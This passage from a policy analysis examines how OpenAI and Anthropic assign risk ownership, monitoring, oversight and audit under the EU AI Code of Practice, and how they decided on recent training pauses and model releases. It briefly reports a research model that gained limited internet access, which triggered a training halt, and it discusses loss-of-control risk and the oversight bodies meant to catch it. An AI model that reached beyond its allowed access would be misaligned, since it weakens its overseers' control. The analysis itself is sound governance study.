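- **Names.** A reader who sees only job titles cannot tell whether a post is vacant or whether one person holds two of them.
- **Reporting lines.** A job title does not show whom the monitor answers to.
- **Audit findings.** These go to the board. A commitment to an annual audit does not reveal what the auditors found or whether anyone acted on it.
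- **Budgets.** Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee resources for the people responsible, but not to publish the figures.

The AI Office will not publish the missing information, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep what companies send it confidential.

It is therefore easier to identify a bad assignment from a published summary than to confirm a good one. If a large company's current document makes its head of research the only person monitoring systemic risk, a reader can conclude that the company does not qualify for the presumption in Measure 8.1. If the document gives the task to an independent risk officer, the reader has a promise to check against later events. If the document doesn't say who has the task, the reader can conclude little, because the Code permits the omission.

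Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues more broadly that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, and that many judgement calls look like technical steps. For example, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it in its published report on Astra, but the report does not identify it as a choice, so readers have little reason to ask who made it.

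Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Providers would show where their own decisions fall on the list. The complaint applies more to the public than to the AI Office, which receives an account of each release decision, can ask for records of other decisions, and can formally demand documents. But each company decides which decisions count as "key", so two companies' records may be hard to compare.

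### Independent comparisons

Several groups have compared companies using public documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, was the first to compare them with the Code and is now mainly of historical interest. It covers the safety frameworks, model documentation and other public papers of more than a dozen companies. For each measure in the Code's third draft, it collects passages that show a company already doing, or promising, something relevant. Most measures have passages from at least five companies.

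The mapping appeared on 11 July 2025, the day after the European Commission published the final Code. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the draft. Stelling and colleagues also say they did not assess legal compliance. Their result weakens the objection that the Code demanded things no company had done. It does not show whether any company had assigned all four responsibilities, because a relevant quotation may match only part of a measure, and the finding covers most measures rather than this one in particular.

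SaferAI's study is more useful here because it scores risk governance separately. It rated twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. It gave vague wording such as "may consider" less credit than a firm commitment. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that combined the best provision from any of the frameworks for each criterion would have scored 75%.

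Four of the criteria are close to the responsibilities in Measure 8.1. The table gives scores for the six signatories in the group of likely systemic-risk providers that had published a framework. It omits Mistral AI, which had not published one.

| Signatory | Risk governance overall | Board risk committee | Risk owners | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
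| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 25% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 25% or less | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 25% or less | 0% | 10% |

No company scored well on all of these criteria. OpenAI described a board committee in detail but no executive risk officer, and Microsoft named risk owners but said little about its board. The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model than at describing who checks the decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on how they decide.

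The researchers suggest that companies have been slow to adopt governance practices that already exist in banking and aviation. That may be right, but companies would get the same scores if they had the practices and left them out of their frameworks. Amazon, for example, scored zero for internal audit because its framework gave internal auditors no role in AI risk, but the company may still have internal auditors.

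High scores also need careful reading. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the study could not establish whether that officer makes the decisions or independently challenges them, and the Code's rule on monitors depends on that difference. The criteria test whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the process is good or the company keeps the commitment. The study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual documentation despite having committed to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on risk governance with 38%.

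These scores describe documents from 2025. The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew.

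Two of the index's six domains are relevant. "Safety frameworks" includes an indicator for risk governance, which covers risk ownership and independent oversight. "Governance and accountability" covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute reports these grades for the signatories it assessed:

| Signatory | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
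|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Mistral AI | F | F |

The index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft. It also does not grade risk governance separately. The experts gave one grade per domain and could weight the indicators as they liked, so a C for safety frameworks could reflect a good division of responsibilities and poor risk thresholds, or the reverse.

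The written findings are more informative than the letters. The Future of Life Institute concludes that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override internal safety advisers, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and clarify who can halt a release.

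Both SaferAI and the index put Anthropic first and OpenAI second among these signatories. The two rankings are not fully independent, because the index took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. SaferAI scored Meta's framework slightly higher overall than Google DeepMind's, 21% to 20%, while the index grades Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI attributed similar disagreements with earlier ratings to its focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, whereas others also counted research and model documentation.

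The index has the same limitation as SaferAI's study. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral AI's F for safety frameworks is the clearest example. The index found no published framework, but the Code does not always require companies to publish one. Mistral AI would have received the same grade whether it had no Framework or had given a complete one to the AI Office.

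## OpenAI's assignment of responsibility

OpenAI assigns responsibility for systemic risk in two documents. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), covers the company's duties under both the Code and California's SB 53. OpenAI calls it the "publicly available summary" of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires, so the AI Office should have a fuller version. Section 6, on allocating responsibility, takes up one of its twenty pages and refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's older, voluntary safety policy, for more detail.

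Section 6 makes only one specific assignment under the Code. It gives systemic risk oversight "for EU purposes" to the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that is the provider of the company's models with systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI also mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", but names no executive who owns or monitors the risks, and no auditor.

As a provider established in the EU, OpenAI Ireland needs no authorised representative, so nobody has the representative's duty under Article 54 to verify OpenAI's compliance. It also cannot use the Code's lighter rules for small companies, however few people it employs, because it belongs to a much larger group.

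### How the two frameworks fit together

When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework applies the relevant parts of that approach to legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and its governance rules come from an April 2025 revision.

The two documents cover different risks. The Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in the 2025 revision. A reader who follows the reference in section 6 to learn who is responsible for manipulation risk will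 therefore find a procedure written for other risks.

OpenAI partly closes this gap elsewhere in the new document, where it says its justification for accepting a model's systemic risks draws on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. It does not say who accepts those risks, but presumably the chief executive does, as with the risks in the older framework.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

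Under Appendix B, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each covered model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review this decision and require reports from management, and the board can reverse the decision.

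The advisory group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The company says it will document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. An objection should therefore be recorded even if the chief executive overrides it.

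The only check that can bind the chief executive is the board, and Appendix B does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand. However, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026), the committee has the final say over the release of new models, including Astra. This is compatible with Appendix B if "final" refers to the board's power to reverse a decision. OpenAI should say whether the committee must approve every release, since that would be a much stronger check than the power to step in afterwards.

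### Who can change the assignment

Section 7 of the Frontier Governance Framework lists who may propose changes: the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. OpenAI then presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes a changelog within 30 days.

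The public summary does not identify who gives final approval to a new version, and presenting an update to a board is not the same as asking for its approval. But for the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group recommends changes and the chief executive decides whether to make them. Since section 6 relies on Appendix B for its detail, the chief executive can change much of the assignment of responsibility, though the board can reverse those changes.

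OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to draw up a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code. The legal department decides which developments the assessment should take into account. No one outside management has a stated role in the assessment.

### Who holds the roles now

OpenAI identifies every role in the two frameworks by title or body and doesn't name individuals. The names of the people in these roles come from company statements and the press, and several changed in 2026.

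Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the Safety and Security Committee, as 凤凰网 reported. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on keeping AI systems under human control, joined it in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Appointing someone who says this in public is some evidence that the board wants a critical overseer.

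The chair of the Safety Advisory Group is harder to identify. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an earlier article about a change in preparedness leadership, names Sandhini Agarwal as chair at the time. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), but the post rotates, so someone else may have become chair before then.

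OpenAI changed its safety leadership in the same month. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety.

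The status of OpenAI's head of preparedness, whose team assessed catastrophic risks, is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these areas. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, has moved to other work. If nobody has replaced him as head of preparedness, section 7 is out of date, and the Code requires OpenAI to correct it and explain the change.

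OpenAI insiders may recognise another oversight body, a "Mission Advisory Council", which neither section 6 nor Appendix B mentions. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to this council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety.

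### The four responsibilities

The table compares what OpenAI has published with the arrangements that earn the presumption in Measure 8.1.

| Responsibility | What OpenAI has made public | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | The Irish board, for EU purposes; the Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework | Probably, if the committee counts |
| Risk ownership | The chief executive accepts the risk; research leaders cover three areas | In part |
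| Risk support and monitoring | Legal and compliance reviews; no executive assigned | Not shown |
| Risk assurance | Security audits and outside assessors; no internal audit role for systemic risk | In part |

#### Oversight

OpenAI describes the Irish board as a full board rather than the specific committee in Measure 8.1. It does not identify the directors or say whether they also work for the company. If they do, they may supervise people who decide their pay and promotion. The board could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, but it has no stated power over training or the company's internal use of models.

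The Safety and Security Committee fits the description far better. An outside academic leads it, it can demand information about decisions, and it is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which is at the top of the group. But the document written for the EU gives it only the task of looking at material updates to the framework. OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence that makes the committee responsible for systemic risk under the Code, and its unpublished Framework may already contain such a sentence.

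#### Ownership

The chief executive is a risk owner in the Code's sense because that person runs the business that creates the risk, accepts the remaining risk and provides the resources to reduce it. The research leaders OpenAI mentioned in August look like the operational managers who should be responsible for parts of the task. Their three subjects match those in the Preparedness Framework but leave out harmful manipulation and much of loss of control, which the Code also covers.

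OpenAI has a plan for responding to serious incidents, with teams to investigate and contain them, but the public summary also does not name an executive in charge of those teams.

#### Monitoring

OpenAI has not publicly assigned monitoring to an executive outside research and product development, and the obvious candidates have problems.

Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so the July reorganisation seems to rule her out. Jain's case is less clear. Reporting to Glaese does not by itself disqualify her, but Heidecke's work as head of safety systems included aligning models and designing reward systems, both of which help shape the product. If Jain's job is the same, she would be monitoring her own teams' work. Someone would also have to show that she can challenge research in practice when her superior runs it.

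The Safety Advisory Group does much of what a monitor should do, such as reviewing risk assessments and checking safeguards. However, it is a group rather than an executive, and OpenAI (2025) described it as "cross-functional", which suggests that its members can include research or product staff.

The chief compliance officer and the general counsel are the best candidates for monitor. Neither would normally be responsible for research or products, and the legal and compliance reviews in section 6 already resemble part of the monitor's job. But checking whether staff follow a procedure is a narrower task than judging whether a model is dangerous. To make either officer the monitor, OpenAI would have to provide technical staff and access to the models, and state in its Framework that the officer holds the role.

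The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who work next to the engineers may understand the models better. This is a good reason to put risk owners in the engineering teams, as OpenAI did, but a monitor outside those teams is still needed.

#### Assurance

Neither framework gives a head of internal audit, or an equivalent, any task relating to systemic risk. Outside auditors do review OpenAI's information security, which matters because stolen model weights are a systemic risk, but a security audit will not establish whether the chief executive had good grounds to release a model.

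The framework of May 2026 adds neither the internal audit nor the executive risk officer that SaferAI had found missing.

OpenAI has since made more progress with external assurance. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This could be a serious form of external assurance if the assessors' findings go to the Safety and Security Committee or the Irish board without passing through management first. OpenAI would still lack the internal function that the presumption requires of a company of its size.

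OpenAI has therefore not publicly shown that it qualifies for the presumption. It may still comply with Measure 8.1, either because its full Framework contains the missing assignments or because it can justify a different division. An official reading that Framework should first check who is assigned the monitoring role, because that is where OpenAI's known organisation conflicts most with the Code.

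### Who decided in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI made several decisions for safety reasons that delayed its work and cost it money. These decisions are better evidence of how the company behaves than the frameworks are, but public accounts rarely identify the person who made them.

#### The August pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and signs that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. The announcement attributes every decision to "we". Appendix B focuses on the release of models, so a pause in training falls under the chief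 executive's general power to make "all final decisions".

The same announcement gives staff close to a training run unusually clear authority to stop it without waiting for an executive. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI does not explain what happens if the teams disagree or who can restart the run. Both points matter because the research team has the most to lose from a long interruption.

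In the April 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it still described the revision as future work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI released it at about the same time. OpenAI imposed stronger safeguards, but the 2025 text did not specify who would have to agree before the company released a Critical model, beyond the usual recommendation and the chief executive's decision.

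#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had chosen not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) attributed the explanation to Jain, who said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

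OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market, and its head of safety explained why. This is the best evidence that the company's safety staff have influence. It is also evidence against the simplest concern about July's reorganisation, that a safety team under a research executive could never stop a product.

It is less clear who stopped this one. Under Appendix B, the decision was the chief executive's to make, whatever Jain recommended. Jain may have persuaded the chief executive, the Safety and Security Committee may have intervened, or everyone may have agreed from the start. The Code's separation of roles matters most when the risk owner wants to go ahead and the monitor objects, and there is no public sign that this happened here. The AI Office should be able to find out from the records OpenAI must keep of its key decisions.

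#### The new review steps

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the pause and new reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to staff use, and then to release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, had already argued that OpenAI should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this practice.

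These reviews move the decision much earlier. Under the older rules, most formal scrutiny came before release, when the company had already spent the money and promised the product. Reviewing a model before staff can use it also suits loss-of-control risks, because these can arise inside the company.

The value of the new reviews as governance depends on who signs them off. The Safety Advisory Group is a natural choice, because the Preparedness Framework already covers some powerful systems that only staff use. If the vice president of research and safety signs instead, the person responsible for the research will also be judging whether it is safe to continue. Neither framework assigns the reviews, because both predate them. OpenAI will have to assign them in the next version of the Framework it sends to the AI Office.

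## Anthropic's assignment of responsibility

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, approve the main decisions about catastrophic risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the directors, usually hear about these decisions afterwards.

Anthropic's assignment of responsibility under Measure 8.1 is weakest on monitoring. The Responsible Scaling Officer appointed in 2024 was also Anthropic's chief science officer, and the safety policy does not assign any other executive to monitor the risk owners. If the same person still holds both posts, Anthropic probably does not qualify for the presumption of fulfilment, unless its Framework assigns monitoring to someone else.

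### Which document is the public summary

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists this version as current. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

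The compliance framework is a better candidate than the Responsible Scaling Policy for the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced an earlier version of the policy, lists the EU Code among the rules Anthropic meets through public documents, including the compliance framework. The choice of risks also supports this reading. Anthropic's transparency page lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code covers manipulation, which Anthropic seems to have added later, since it was missing from the December 2025 announcement. The Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber offence or manipulation.

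However, Anthropic's detailed explanation of who approves what is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Any conclusion based on that voluntary policy is provisional, because the compliance framework, or the full Framework that the AI Office holds, may assign roles that the policy does not. Those frameworks are the first place for an official to look for an executive who monitors systemic risk.

### From risk assessment to release

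Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. This is separate from the Model Report that the Code requires for each model. Under version 3.4, the company's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees, and usually some outsiders, criticise the draft.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust.

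As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that its models add little danger because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. The exception makes sense, since a company in a race will find this argument especially convenient. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may influence whether the argument's role counts as "major".

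| Person or body | May decide or approve | Is consulted or told |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal and outside feedback on the draft |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, plus development and release decisions and the interpretation of the policy | Reports of possible breaches |
| Board | Changes to the policy; Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Other Risk Reports, after approval; the choice of external reviewers |
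| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; the choice of external reviewers; whether to demand an external review | Other Risk Reports, after approval; changes to the policy |
| External reviewers | Nothing | The Risk Report, on which they comment in public |

Anthropic does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. Since both must approve a Risk Report, either can presumably block it.

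Anthropic also releases models between Risk Reports. These releases fall under the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve them. If Anthropic starts using a particularly risky model internally between reports, the next report must explain how Anthropic made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

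### The Responsible Scaling Officer

AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, had taken on the role, and that Anthropic was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the work across teams. The report appears to date from the policy's revision in October 2024. Version 3.4 mentions the role without naming who holds it, so it does not show whether Kaplan still does.

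If he does, Anthropic has assigned risk ownership well at the top. The chief executive runs the whole business and a chief science officer would normally have a large part in its research, so both can change the work that creates the risk. Responsibility below them is less clear. The policy mentions "internal subject matter experts" but does not make particular managers responsible for specific risks, such as biological risk.

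#### The case that Anthropic misses the presumption

The same facts count against Kaplan as a monitor, because Measure 8.1 bars the monitoring executive from also being responsible for research or product development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had left the Responsible Scaling Officer's role unclear. Version 3.4 partly clarifies it. The role involves at least decision-making, since the officer and the chief executive together make the final decisions on Risk Reports.

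A Responsible Scaling Officer with no research or product duties could veto a release and still be a monitor, just as a bank's chief risk officer may have the right to refuse a large loan without becoming a lender. But with a chief science officer in the post, both people who must approve a Risk Report help run the business that creates the risk. The officer also oversees how well the company implements the policy, so they would be checking research for which they share responsibility.

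The title "chief science officer" suggests that Kaplan manages research. Anthropic could reply that the title is for a senior scientist and that other executives manage research, but this would need evidence, such as a list of who reports to Kaplan and who sets the research budget.

Anthropic has few other obvious candidates for the role. In October 2024 it described plans for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. Such a council might monitor the risk of stolen model weights, but its remit would not cover whether a model can help make a weapon or deceive its developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found no standing committee to advise Anthropic's management on risk, and version 3.4 still relies on asking for feedback for each report.

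#### The case for a different arrangement

Even without the presumption, Anthropic could argue that its arrangement suits the company. A scientist who understands the models may notice a misleading test that a lawyer or finance chief would miss, and a co-founder has the standing to stop a training run. The policy also places checks on that person. The board and the Trust receive each Risk Report along with the internal feedback on it, at least 200 employees can read the unredacted version, and the Trust can order an external review.

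These checks provide part of the oversight a monitor would. Employees can point out weak reasoning, but they have their own work to do and may own shares in the company. External reviewers are more independent, but their comments come late. If the two officers approve a Risk Report on 1 March and the board and the Trust receive it the next day, the reviewers must have it by 9 March, and Anthropic will ask for their comments by 8 April. A model released on 10 March would by then have been in use for about four weeks. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider a report.

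Embedded evaluators, a newer check, may be the most useful. They are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to using them in the autumn of 2026. It has since begun working with some, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Embedded evaluators can follow the work as it happens, as a monitor should. If they can also take concerns directly to the Trust, Anthropic could reasonably argue that its arrangement serves the same purpose as the standard one.

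Anthropic would still have to explain why it did not give the monitoring to another executive. Cost can hardly be the reason. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock market filing, put its money on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic could keep Kaplan as risk owner, with his veto, and make someone outside research and products the monitor. It would lose very little expertise and would remove the main obstacle to the presumption.

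### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's policy refers to the board as a whole rather than to a specific committee, so the board probably does not qualify for the oversight role. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more promising candidate, if it counts as a "suitable independent body".

Anthropic set up the Trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which trustees manage for a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which five trustees would elect one of the company's five directors at first and three later. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned listing, the Trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.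 The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

The trustees are thus more independent than most board committees, whose members typically own shares. They also get the information they need for oversight, including regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, they have been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed their approval. Without those powers, the Trust would have depended on management for its information and for the choice of who could check it.

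There are three objections to counting the Trust as a suitable overseer:

- **It usually hears about decisions late.** This matters less than it may seem, because the Code does not require the overseer to approve each release. But if the Trust disagrees with a release, its strongest power is to replace directors, which is a slow way to stop a launch.
- **Others may be able to overrule it.** Under the filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.
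- **It may lack technical expertise.** Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One of the trustees appointed in 2026 is Ben Bernanke, the economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The filing does list AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, and the Trust can use external reviewers to fill gaps.

The Trust probably qualifies as a suitable independent body. The most serious objection is that founders and employees could overrule it, but a board committee has a similar weakness, since shareholders can normally replace its members. The Code also doesn't require the overseer to make the final decision on who controls the company.

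Anthropic would still have to make the Trust responsible for overseeing all the systemic risks in the Code. The policy requires briefings on the Risk Reports, which must cover the policy's own threats but need not cover cyber offence or harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Framework may already give the Trust this wider responsibility.

### Internal and outside reviewers

Anthropic does better on external assurance than on internal assurance. Under its policy, it regularly reviews its implementation internally, but it does not specify who conducts the review or receives the results. A head of internal audit who reports to the board or the Trust would satisfy the Code's description, but a review by the Responsible Scaling Officer's own staff would not.

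About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the chief executive signed a Risk Report and that the board received it, but would not judge whether its assessment of a model's danger was correct.

External reviewers of Risk Reports assess the substance of each report's reasoning, list their disagreements and judge whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers can publish criticism of the company as long as they protect confidential information.

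These reviews are compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the published version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part is the research threshold, Anthropic must now obtain an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model.

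Below the threshold, external review happens only if Anthropic volunteers or the Trust asks for it. The Trust's use of its power to ask would therefore be good evidence of whether it acts as an overseer. The power has existed only since April 2026, so one or two years of Risk Reports will be more informative than the wording of the policy.

### Who changed the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board therefore has more control over these changes than over most releases. This approval procedure covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the Framework for the Code needs its own.

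Anthropic's changelog explains each change but not how the board voted, what the Trust advised or whether either of them altered a proposal. Some of the changes affected the very tests that the two officers must apply:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed the insider threats that the ASL-3 security standard must withstand |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
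| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Trust powers over external review and a right to regular briefings |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold and limited who must see fully unredacted Risk Reports |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk. That may be right, but an independent monitor's opinion would have been valuable, because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 protections.

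Version 3.0 was the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that in the first version Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version treats the safest course as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow that course alone, because if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace.

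The rewrite made the division of responsibility more important. Under a fixed rule, the main task is to establish whether a model has reached the limit. Now the company must also judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks. That judgment leaves much more room for error, and the two executives who make it have an interest in the company's success.

The July 2026 change to the research threshold raises a similar concern. Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold merely because AI progress would be much slower without that model, so long as the overall pace is steady or falling. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, which is a coherent aim. But crossing the threshold can make an external review compulsory, so the two officers proposed a change that affects when outsiders must review the officers' own decisions. The board had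 to approve the change, which is a safeguard if the directors recognized its effect on external review.

### The delay to the next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects that include alignment.

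The delay of at least six weeks puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also counts against Mowshowitz's conclusion from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, because Anthropic has slowed down alone, at least for a short period.

The announcement is less helpful as evidence about who is responsible. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to require a higher standard, but named no one. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, so the officer and the chief executive probably made this one together. The board or the Trust may have pressed for it, or may only have heard about it. As with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, there is no public sign that a monitor had to overrule a reluctant risk owner.

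The decision to start training in January may be more revealing. Someone will have to judge whether security and alignment have improved enough, while each further week of delay costs more. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for its record of that decision, including the standard it applied, who judged that it had been met, and whether anyone objected.

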